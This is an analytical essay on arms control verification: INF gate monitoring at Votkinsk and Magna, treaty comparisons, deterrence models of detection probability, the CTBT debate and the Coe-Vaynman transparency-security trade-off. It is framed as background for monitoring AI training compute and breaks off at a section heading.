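# Verification in arms control: whether it is needed, whether it keeps states out, and what this means for monitoring AI training compute

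## What a verification regime consists of

Verification in arms control means checking whether states keep their promises about weapons. Treaties differ enormously in how much verification they provide for. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while under a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty each side kept a resident team outside a missile plant on the other's soil for almost thirteen years. Governments have argued about inspection since 1946, when the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for inspections to guard against the military use of atomic energy (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Since then, people have disputed whether a treaty needs verification at all and whether verification discourages states from joining. These disputes now matter outside weapons policy because researchers who propose international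 limits on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model) look to these treaties for examples to follow.

### From obligation to response

A verification regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which the parties to a treaty judge whether the others comply. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) had all the usual parts and is the easiest example to follow. The text and official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) start from the obligation of the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never have one again. A total ban is easier to check than a limit on numbers, because a single missile found after the deadline proves a violation, whereas checking a limit requires counting the missiles.

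The next component is the declaration, a party's own report of the sites, stocks or activities that the treaty covers. The two INF parties listed their missiles, launchers and support sites, with locations, as of 1 November 1987, and updated the list every six months. Inspectors can then compare what they find with the declaration.

Monitoring is the collection of information about a party's conduct by satellites, sensors or people on site. Monitoring by people on site is called inspection. Inspections began on 1 July 1988 at 26 facilities in the United States and Western Europe and 126 Soviet sites (Los Angeles Times, 1988). After a first round to check the declarations, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to declared or formerly declared sites. This quota later fell to 15 and then to 10.

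Someone then has to judge whether each party has complied. Under the INF Treaty, each government decided this for itself. Either one could take a complaint to a joint Special Verification Commission, which could discuss it but not rule on it. The treaty set no penalties, so if talks failed to settle a violation, the remedy it provided was withdrawal on six months' notice.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are distinct, though people often conflate them. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. Monitoring supplies the information. For example, recording a heavy railcar with a sensor is monitoring, and concluding that the railcar held a permitted missile is verification. Enforcement is what other states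 do in response to a finding of non-compliance. According to the handbook, verification cannot replace enforcement, because inspectors have little influence over a state that does not care whether it is caught. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006), a former under secretary of the US Air Force, recalls the strategist Fred Iklé's question of what comes after detection, and doubts that economic sanctions are an effective response.

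The end of the INF Treaty supports this point. Mayhew and colleagues attribute its collapse in 2019 to accusations on both sides that the commission could not resolve. The treaty had no end date, but its inspection rights lasted only thirteen years from 1988, so by 2019 neither side could send inspectors to check its suspicions.

### Ways of collecting the information

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses without access to the other's territory. SALT I, the US-Soviet agreement of 1972 that froze the building of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, relied on them alone, but they still required cooperation. According to Chayes, the two sides agreed not to attack each other's satellites or deliberately conceal things, and they opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite was due overhead. INF made similar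 cooperation a legal obligation for its first three years. Six times a year, one side could ask the other to open the launcher shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and move the missiles outside. National technical means suit large, stationary objects. Chayes notes that remote technology was never adequate for chemical or biological weapons, which leave little for a satellite to photograph.

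A routine inspection is a regular visit to a declared site that doesn't stem from an accusation. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept such visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the inspectors take samples and measurements to check the declaration. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to monitor the site.

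A challenge inspection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) provides for, takes place at short notice because one party suspects another of breaking the treaty. The site may be undeclared. A trigger is the fact, threshold or request that sets an inspection in motion or, in other rules, creates a duty to declare. For a challenge inspection, the trigger is the accusing state's request. A treaty body may then be able to stop the inspection or may have to approve it, a step called screening. On site, managed access lets the inspected state shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, for instance by covering equipment, as long as it still shows that it complies.

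Continuous monitoring keeps people or instruments in place all year round. INF used it at two factories.

### The inspector at the plant gate

The plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, the missile that the United States most wanted to eliminate. It was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official US history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage measured 2.87 metres while the SS-25's measured 3.07. Much of the American inspection effort at Votkinsk went into telling the two missiles apart without unpacking them.

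The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant, watch its exits around the clock and patrol its perimeter. They could not go in. The inspection protocol, which FAS reproduces, sets out what happened at the gate:

1. The plant declared any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, before the shipment reached the gate, and stated whether a missile of that size was inside.
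2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle on its way out. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but supposedly carried no such missile, the Soviet side had to show that any large container or covered object inside was harmless.
4. If it did carry a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister from outside and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look in, with the missile still inside.

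Imaging was the hard part. The Americans' X-ray machine for railcars, CargoScan, was not working until March 1990, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. According to FAS, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, but Soviet officials had not yet accepted the machine as ready for use and would not let the railcar be scanned. It sat under American watch for eight days. On 9 March the plant took it away and sent out two more railcars, also unscanned. The American commander had the first canister opened and photographed, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. A joint group of experts then spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month.

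Inspection was simpler in Utah. The United States had no plant that assembled a missile resembling a banned one, so for reciprocity it opened Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II, to Soviet inspectors. According to FAS, the plant covered 185 acres behind a two-mile double fence, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Soviet team chose not to install an imaging system. FAS reports that its inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. A later agreement cut the length to 3.25 metres.

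Neither team could see what went on inside the factory, or see parts smaller than a missile stage, which could leave in an ordinary lorry. Short-notice inspections did not cover missile production plants, so inspectors could monitor production only from the gate. The treaty also gave them no right to visit sites that had never been declared, so finding a secret assembly hall elsewhere would have been left to satellites and spies. Monitoring the gate closed off the easiest way to cheat, which was to hide banned missiles among permitted ones at a plant already equipped to build them. The arrangement ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Making the World Safer*, a page from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

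### Who does the inspecting

At Votkinsk and Magna, the two parties inspected each other. The inspectors were citizens of the state that sent them, reported to their own government, and could not disclose what they learned without its permission. This arrangement works between two powers of similar strength that each have satellites, analysts and something to offer in exchange. It works poorly for a treaty with over a hundred members, because most of them could not afford to inspect anyone.

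Multilateral treaties therefore tend to assign verification to an international body. The IAEA does it for the NPT, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does it for the CWC. Every member benefits from the findings, including states with little or no intelligence service, and a verdict from such a body is harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another. But Chayes observes that members start to doubt the organisation's own objectivity and competence. International bodies also have less money, so they buy time on satellites instead of owning them, and a cheating state that learns when the satellite passes can stop work until it has gone.

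The evidence from Iraq supports both sides. Iraq evaded the IAEA's inspectors before 1991, which damaged the agency's credibility. But in 2003 a special UN inspection team with wider powers came closer to the truth about Iraqi weapons than US intelligence did. Inspectors' powers probably matter more here than who they work for.

### Joining a treaty

A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join. It is usually bound only once it ratifies the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. A treaty enters into force on the date it starts to bind its parties. The US and Soviet leaders signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, the US Senate gave its consent on 27 May 1988, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June, when the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification. The two countries also signed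 SALT II in 1979, but it never entered into force. The United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though both sides kept to it for some years.

Treaties with many members set a threshold of ratifications for entry into force. The CWC needed 65. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. In law, accession means joining in a single step, without having signed first. Here it means joining by any legal route, because an objection to inspectors can keep a state out by stopping either its government from signing or its parliament from ratifying.

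### The main treaties compared

The table runs from the least intrusive checking to the most, going by how far outsiders may enter a party's territory.

| Treaty | Status | How parties check | Right of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | In force since 1975 | Consultation, complaint to the UN Security Council, voluntary data exchange | None |
| SALT I | 1972–1977 | National technical means | None |
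| Mine Ban Convention | In force since 1999 | Yearly reports by each party | Fact-finding mission, if the parties authorise one |
| CTBT | Signed in 1996, not in force | Worldwide network of seismic and other sensors | On-site inspection by vote, once in force |
| New START | 2011–2026 | National technical means, data exchange, notifications | Up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | In force since 1997 | Declarations, routine inspection by the OPCW | Declared military and industrial sites; challenge inspection elsewhere |
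| INF | 1988–2019 | National technical means, declarations, short-notice inspection | Declared sites; resident inspectors at one plant gate on each side |

The last two rows could go in either order. The CWC does not station inspectors permanently at factory gates, but its inspections cover private industry in nearly every country and, on paper, undeclared sites.

### After New START

New START was the last treaty to cap the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The parties inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, and NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 25,000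 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime. Russia suspended its part in the inspections after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the caps stayed in force until 5 February 2026. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites lapsed at the same time.

The multilateral treaties are still in force: the NPT with its IAEA inspections, the CWC, the BWC and the Mine Ban Convention, although five states that border Russia have recently left the Mine Ban Convention. The 1963 treaty that bans all but underground nuclear tests and the 1974 US-Soviet treaty that limits the size of underground tests are also in force. The CTBT's sensors are running, although the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. None of these treaties limits how many nuclear weapons the United States or Russia may deploy.

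Nothing has filled that gap. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported from Moscow that Russia had offered to extend the limits and that Washington had declined to discuss an extension under present conditions. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

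## Whether verification is necessary, and how much is enough

People who insist on verification usually reason from three premises:

1. A state can gain by cheating on an arms treaty, because it keeps a weapon that its rivals have given up.
2. It can cheat in secret, so the others won't find out unless they have a way of checking.
3. Only a good chance of getting caught will restrain it.

Each of the three premises holds for some weapons but not for others. If all three hold, an unverified treaty binds only honest states, so a prudent government should refuse to join.

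A state gains nothing by cheating on a ban if the weapon isn't worth having. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave this reason in 1976 for accepting the Biological Weapons Convention, as Allan Krass recounts in *The politics of verification* (1985), a chapter of his book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The agency admitted that the ban would be difficult to verify, especially in closed societies. But it doubted that biological weapons were much use and thought they would not significantly change the military balance between nuclear powers. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the treaty did not require the United States to give up anything it still wanted. Paula DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that the Senate approved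 the convention even though it had looked hard to verify throughout the negotiations.

How easily a state can hide a violation also depends on the weapon. A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris across borders, so the parties to the 1963 treaty banning such tests could rely on their own sensors. Krass observes that before the SALT talks, the superpowers only made agreements that were easy to monitor from outside, such as the 1963 treaty, or where they thought verification was unimportant, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

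States also have reasons to comply other than fear of detection. A government may think the treaty serves its interests, or it may want to avoid the stigma of a weapon that most of the world abhors. Supporters of a mine ban without inspectors relied on that stigma. Soviet diplomats went further and argued that states join treaties in order to keep them, so verification should not start from total distrust. Krass quotes Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador at the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, who said that settling controls first, as the Americans demanded, was like arguing over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear is still in the woods. Krass offers an American reply, that hunters may have wasted their time if they shoot the bear before they know whether the skin will keep.

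### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The BWC is the hardest case for the view that interest and stigma alone can sustain a ban. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built up a large secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet Union blamed tainted meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the programme's size only after one of its scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States, Britain and Russia then set up a three-way process to bring Russia into full compliance, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001). A later attempt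 to add an inspection protocol to the convention failed.

The American agency had judged what biological weapons were worth to a nuclear power, but compliance depended on how much Soviet leaders valued them, which was evidently a great deal. A ban that serves every party's interest needs no inspectors, but each government has to guess how the others see their interests, and here the guess was wrong. Stigma didn't help either, because a state suffers none for a programme nobody knows about. Landmines are different because their casualties are hard to hide. A ban on secretly possessing a weapon still needs someone to expose violators, though that person can be a defector rather than an inspector.

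The case has limits as an argument for inspection. Nothing that has come out since suggests that the programme upset the nuclear balance, so the agency's other judgement may well have been right. Inspectors also might not have caught the programme, because a biological weapons plant closely resembles a vaccine plant.

### How likely detection must be

The third premise leaves open how good the chance of getting caught has to be. That depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Let G be the state's gain if it cheats and nobody finds out, L its loss if the others catch it, and p the chance that they do. Set the value of complying at zero. On average, cheating is then worth

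(1 − p)G − pL

and it does not pay when this is below zero, which means that (1 − p)G is less than pL. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

p > G/(G + L)

Suppose G is 3. If L is 7, the chance of detection must be above 3/10. If L is only 1, it must be above 3/4, so the weaker penalty requires monitoring that is two and a half times as likely to detect a violation.

This helps with a disagreement that Krass describes over underground nuclear tests. Some analysts wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret test, while others thought 30 per cent would be enough to deter a violator. A government that wants to know whether the other side is complying will prefer 90 per cent, but one that just wants to deter cheating needs 90 per cent only if the cheater would gain about nine times as much as it would lose. If the gain is 3 and the loss is 7, cheating breaks even at a 30 per cent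 chance of detection.

Krass himself had little faith in such models. Seismologists can use the background noise at each station and its distance from the blast to calculate the chance of detecting an explosion of a given size. No comparable method gives a number for the military value of a few small secret tests, or for the political cost of being caught. Deterrence also depends on a government's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Krass thought some secrecy about monitoring was useful because it left cheaters unsure of what the other side could see. Paul Warnke, who led the American team at SALT II, suspected that the Soviet Union underrated US monitoring and would have worried more about cheating if it had known more.

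### After detection

The condition also explains why good monitoring can fail to deter. Fred Iklé, whose question Chayes recalled, made the point in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), and again in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". He argued that a government deciding whether to cheat considers both the risk of detection and what would happen afterward. If it thinks it can discourage, dodge or absorb the response, even a high chance of detection won't stop it.

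Roberts explains that Iklé divided the possible military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation before the treaty, for example by resuming the tests or rebuilding the weapons that the injured side had given up. Iklé thought that these would deter little and described the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". They make L zero in the condition, so the threshold becomes G/G, or 1. Even a cheater certain to be caught would end up no worse off than if it had complied. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off, for instance through an arms build-up that goes beyond what it had faced before. But the side that imposes them has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

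Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget, and he doubted that governments would keep up economic sanctions when other policies seemed more important. Any doubt that a penalty will be imposed lowers the loss a cheater expects if caught. If the penalty would be a loss of 7 but the other states would impose it only one time in seven, the expected loss is 1, and the required chance of detection rises from 0.30 to 0.75.

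A firm response to a violation is less likely when a treaty has many members, because the violation may threaten only a few of them. In 2001 Roberts noted that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian members little interest in Iraq's. Trade can also discourage a firm response. DeSutter, in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), gives the example of Iran, whose trading partners would have had to give up profits and perhaps jobs at home for a vague benefit to the treaty.

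Governments have to agree that a violation has taken place before anyone can respond to it. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty had required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Washington then discovered that Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them as well. According to DeSutter in The Foreign Service Journal, none of the three countries belonged to the treaty, so whether there was a violation depended on whether the Soviet Union still "possessed" missiles that it said it had given away. The Bush administration accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but that did not settle who possessed the missiles.

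Between 2013 and the collapse of the INF Treaty, American officials raised what they considered a Russian violation with senior Russians more than 30 times, according to former State Department official Christopher Ford in New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*. Russia did not return to compliance. Better sensors would have added little, because the United States had already concluded that Russia was violating the treaty.

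Other cases are more encouraging. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) takes up Iklé's question in four historical cases, including the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States spotted the radar in 1983 and complained for years that its location broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The radar was too large to hide or move, and by 1989 Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the West, so it is hard to say how much the complaints alone achieved. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring about North Korea's concessions in the early 1990s. North Korea still went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

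### "Adequate" and "effective"

If no treaty can guarantee detection, governments need a standard for deciding when monitoring is good enough. Nixon told his SALT negotiators that an agreement had to be "adequately verifiable", and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. Krass writes that under Nixon, Ford and Carter this meant US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

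Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that this standard put a cheater in a "double bind". Cheating on a scale small enough to hide would gain the Soviet Union too little to justify the political risk, and the United States would discover any significant cheating in time to respond. In the deterrence condition, p rises as G rises, so a monitoring system can miss small violations and still deter cheating.

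The weakness of this reasoning is that people disagree about what is small. Krass gives the example of a proposed ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs. Its supporters would have called verification adequate if it could detect secret production equal to more than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Such a system could miss about one per cent of the stockpile a year, which is 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or one tonne of plutonium. Krass calculated that this was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. That many weapons would have been a marginal addition to the arsenals of the time, and a cheater would still have had to secretly build them and the missiles to carry them. But Brown thought it would be politically disastrous for a president to defend such a figure.

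Some critics rejected the idea that only militarily significant violations count. Those whom Krass calls legalists thought that every violation mattered, because a state that gets away with small ones will try larger ones. Others distrusted the Soviet Union so deeply that they treated a lack of evidence as suspicious. They liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass points out that this is a tautology, which would be just as true if the Soviets were hiding nothing. No amount of evidence can prove that a state has never broken a treaty anywhere, so a government that insists on such proof will not be able to sign any treaty.

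The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, still wanted to detect real threats in time, but he also wanted rules that would create fewer ambiguous situations, which required more cooperation from the other side. Krass dismissed the new word as mostly symbolic. Later usage tends to support him, since by 2010 supporters of treaties that conservatives opposed were also calling them "effectively verifiable".

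DeSutter gives the word a more definite meaning in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). She calls a treaty effectively verifiable if the United States and its allies are better at detecting violations than the other parties are at hiding them, if the verification is appropriate to those parties' record and the damage a violation could do, and if there is time to reverse that damage. She says that no agreement is 100 per cent verifiable. Her last requirement amounts to Iklé's question, which the older definition also covered because it included detection in time to respond.

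The two camps disagree most about how much a small military advantage is worth. Krass observes that officials who believed a secure ability to retaliate was enough could tolerate some cheating, while those who thought nuclear superiority brought political power could not. The standard of verification also has to rise as arsenals shrink. Fifty hidden warheads would have added about 3 per cent to the 1,550 that New START allowed each side, but they would add 50 per cent to an arsenal of 100. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) also wants a higher standard than New START's for any treaty that includes China and covers small mobile weapons, because these weapons are easier to hide.

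### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a complete nuclear test ban show how governments settle on a standard in practice. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked to inspect every tremor its experts could not identify, then a fraction of them, and later a fixed 20 a year. Under President Kennedy the figure fell to between 10 and 20, then to eight and then to seven, and Krass reports that the Americans had a secret fall-back of six. The Soviet Union raised its offer from none to three.

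*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both governments' numbers in early 1963 as political judgements about how much uncertainty each should accept. American negotiators insisted that the number was a technical question, yet a growing group of American experts thought three inspections would be enough to deter cheating. Seismologists could estimate roughly how many tremors would remain unidentified, but setting a quota also required judging how much the Soviet Union would gain from a secret test (G) and how badly it would suffer if caught (L).

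The two sides were four inspections apart, but that was not the only reason the ban failed. They also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty, and Krass thinks they were much further apart than the numbers suggest. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, based a general argument on the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the debate, because instruments can detect only so much and every method of evasion has drawbacks. Within those limits, the people whose support the treaty needs must reach a political agreement on how much verification is adequate. Gallagher finds that the assumptions about verification that dominate American policy make this agreement harder to reach and to keep. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher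 (2019) widens the criticism, objecting to the treatment of arms control as a mainly technical way of making deterrence more stable.

Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity to weaken the tremor that reaches distant seismographs. The effect is real, but a cheater would need the right geology and would have to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without being detected. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all of this would go smoothly, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Krass's chapter, accuses opponents of the 1970s test treaties of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw.

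A treaty's supporters can, in turn, misuse Gallagher's thesis to dismiss real doubts. One way to tell a real doubt from a pretext is to see whether the critic would support the treaty if the gap in verification were closed. Krass mentions a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons that the Reagan administration called unverifiable, although, according to one analysis, many administration officials did not want such a ban at all.

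### The Senate's rejection of the test ban

The US Senate rejected the CTBT in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed a two-thirds majority. According to the Arms Control Association's *Editor's Note*, one of the more common objections was that states could cheat with very small or well-hidden explosions. But some opponents objected to the ban itself. Days before the vote, Spring (1999) warned senators in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaty would permanently bar the United States from testing.

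Monitoring improved over the next decade. The physicist David Hafemeister concluded that the treaty was effectively verifiable, and the Arms Control Association said that the objection about hidden tests had lost its technical credibility. An article supporting ratification in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued more cautiously that no cheater could be confident of hiding an explosion big enough to threaten US security. This is the "adequate" standard of the 1970s, under which smaller explosions might go unnoticed.

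The United States still has not ratified the treaty. Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, now bases the case against it on claims that Russia and China are already conducting low-yield explosive tests, and that Russia exploits a looser definition of a test. Gallagher's supporters can point out that the opposition persisted even though the sensors improved. The sceptics can answer that they warned about small, deniable tests in 1999. If the allegations are true, the sceptics were right that states would cheat at this level. The treaty could still be verifiable in the sense its supporters meant, depending on whether such small tests give Russia or China a military advantage worth worrying about.

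### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics think that better verification would not rescue arms control. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that rival states need arms control because they are hostile to each other, and that the same hostility prevents them from agreeing on anything important. If Gray is right, inspections are irrelevant because states will never sign a treaty that would restrain a determined rival. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, continues this criticism and finds that over a century the United States has repeatedly lost out by expecting other parties to keep their word.

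Gray's argument explains a lot. Krass, who favoured arms control, also believed that changes in political relations affect verification far more than verification affects political relations. The INF Treaty came after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. But hostile states can still share an interest in avoiding expensive or dangerous competition. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Between Iklé's article and 2001, the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures. Roberts finds a good deal of compliance by many states, but also serious violations in every decade. His findings fit neither the view that arms control must fail nor the view that states generally keep their promises.

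DeSutter's objection is harder to answer because it applies to treaties that states do sign. She warns in The Foreign Service Journal against "feel-good verification", meaning inspections with almost no chance of finding a violation. Such inspections may be worse than none, because governments that believe the problem is solved stop looking for other ways to deal with the threat, and a state that knows the inspectors will find nothing has more reason to cheat. In the deterrence condition, weak inspections barely raise p, and the false confidence they create lowers L because nobody has prepared a response. Iraq's evasion of the IAEA's routine inspections before 1991 is a good example.

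The usual reply is that a government should compare an imperfect treaty with having no treaty. When a senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he was "adequately faithful", Brown said it would depend on the alternative. People also disagreed about the right comparison for New START. *Verification and the New START Treaty* (DeSutter 2010) argued that the treaty was much less verifiable than the START treaty it replaced and would leave the United States knowing much less about Russian missiles. The Arms Control Association (2010) answered that this comparison missed the point, because the new inspections and data exchanges only had to be able to check the new limits.

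A treaty with fewer or simpler limits needs less checking, so New START could have weaker verification than START and still be verifiable. But the old inspections had also produced information that was useful for its own sake, and DeSutter was right to count its loss as a disadvantage. When New START expired, the United States lost the rest of that information along with the limits. Her warning about false confidence applies most to inspections in which inspectors cannot find what they are looking for. It applies much less to a system like the one at Votkinsk, where inspectors watched one gate for one kind of object and everyone knew what they could not see.

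## Why monitoring that reassures one side can endanger the other

Evidence that a state is complying often comes mixed with information that would help an enemy in a war. If the Soviet Union had let American inspectors into the assembly halls at Votkinsk, they would have been more likely to catch a violation, but they would also have seen how the plant built the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Even a Soviet government that meant to comply therefore had a reason to keep them out. The deterrence condition leaves out this risk. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

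The two political scientists ask why rivals don't make deals that produce the same political outcome without weapons, since weapons are expensive and both sides would be better off. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't fully explain the lack of such deals, because a state can make its conduct visible by letting the other side in. Yet some states keep inspectors out even when they have nothing to hide.

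### The model

Two states, A and B, divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. B could build a new weapon, and A would like to stop it. Each period goes as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of what they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring or stay closed. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
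3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. The investment costs B something and succeeds only some of the time.
4. At the start of the next period, A may detect the investment. Its chances are better if B is open.

The costly action can be an invasion, support for a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up to match B's. A's monitoring can miss an investment but never raises a false alarm. False alarms would make deals harder, because A might punish B even though B had complied.

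Without a deal, B arms, and it stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. As Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix, B isn't trying to hide its arming, which A expects anyway, so in this model its secrecy isn't evidence of guilt.

Under a deal, B gives up the weapon and A rewards it with a larger share. If A detects cheating, the reward ends. In a "closed" deal, A relies on its own satellites and spies, as both sides did under SALT I. If these are too weak to deter cheating, the deal has to be "open", and an open deal must meet two requirements. The first is the transparency requirement:

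δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − Pᴮ)

The second is the security requirement:

1 + δWᴬ − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Cᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The values in the table are an illustration and do not come from Coe and Vaynman.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period's payoffs relative to this one's | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of the disputed issues over all periods | 10 |
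| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of that investment | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects the investment | 0.3 while B is closed |
| Wᴬ, Wᴮ | Value of conflict to A and to B while B is open | 6 and 3, before any added monitoring |
| N | Value of conflict to B once it has the weapon | 7 |
| Cᴮ | What B gets without a deal if it is closed and has no weapon | 3 |
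| Pᴬ, Pᴮ | What A and B get if A punishes B for cheating | Wᴬ and Wᴮ |
| S | What the deal saves: 1/(1 − δ) − Pᴬ − Pᴮ | 1 |

The transparency requirement concerns B's temptation to cheat in secret while the monitors are still there. The right side is B's expected gain, which is the benefit of the weapon if the investment works, minus the investment's cost. The left side is B's expected loss. B loses S, the largest reward A can offer for compliance, if A discovers either a working weapon or a failed investment.

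The security requirement limits the combined value of what each side could get by openly abandoning the deal. A could use what it had learned from monitoring to attack or arm. B could shut out the monitors and then start arming. If the combined value of these two options, plus the 1 that the states have already divided in the current period, exceeds the total value, no division can satisfy both states.

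In the illustration, A would rather act against B than watch it arm, so without a deal A ends up with 6 and B with 3. The conflict destroys the other 1 of the 10, which a deal would save. A closed deal has to meet the transparency requirement with A's unaided detection. The requirement is then 0.9(0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.62, where τ is A's chance of detection, so τ must be at least 0.61. A's unaided chance is 0.3, so they make no closed deal.

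Suppose B now allows more monitoring, and each unit of added detection moves an amount s from B's conflict value to A's. Raising detection from 0.3 to 0.8, for example, moves half of s. A larger s makes the trade-off more severe.

| s | Lowest detection that deters cheating | Highest detection that is safe for B | Open deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.00 | Possible |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.92 | Possible |
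| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Only just possible |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | Impossible |

The safe limit on detection falls as s rises, because A's conflict value can increase by only about 0.31 before A would do better to break the deal. That allows 0.62 of extra detection at s = 0.5 but only 0.21 at s = 1.5. The level of detection needed to deter B rises with s, because A must receive more to keep it from exploiting what it knows, which leaves less to reward B.

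Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This conclusion assumes that B can't achieve much within a single period. In the illustration, if B's chance of getting the weapon in one period were 0.3 instead of 0.2, even certain detection would not support a deal, because B would too often have the weapon before A could react. Even perfect inspection may be too slow for a weapon that a state can build very quickly.

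### What makes the trade-off severe

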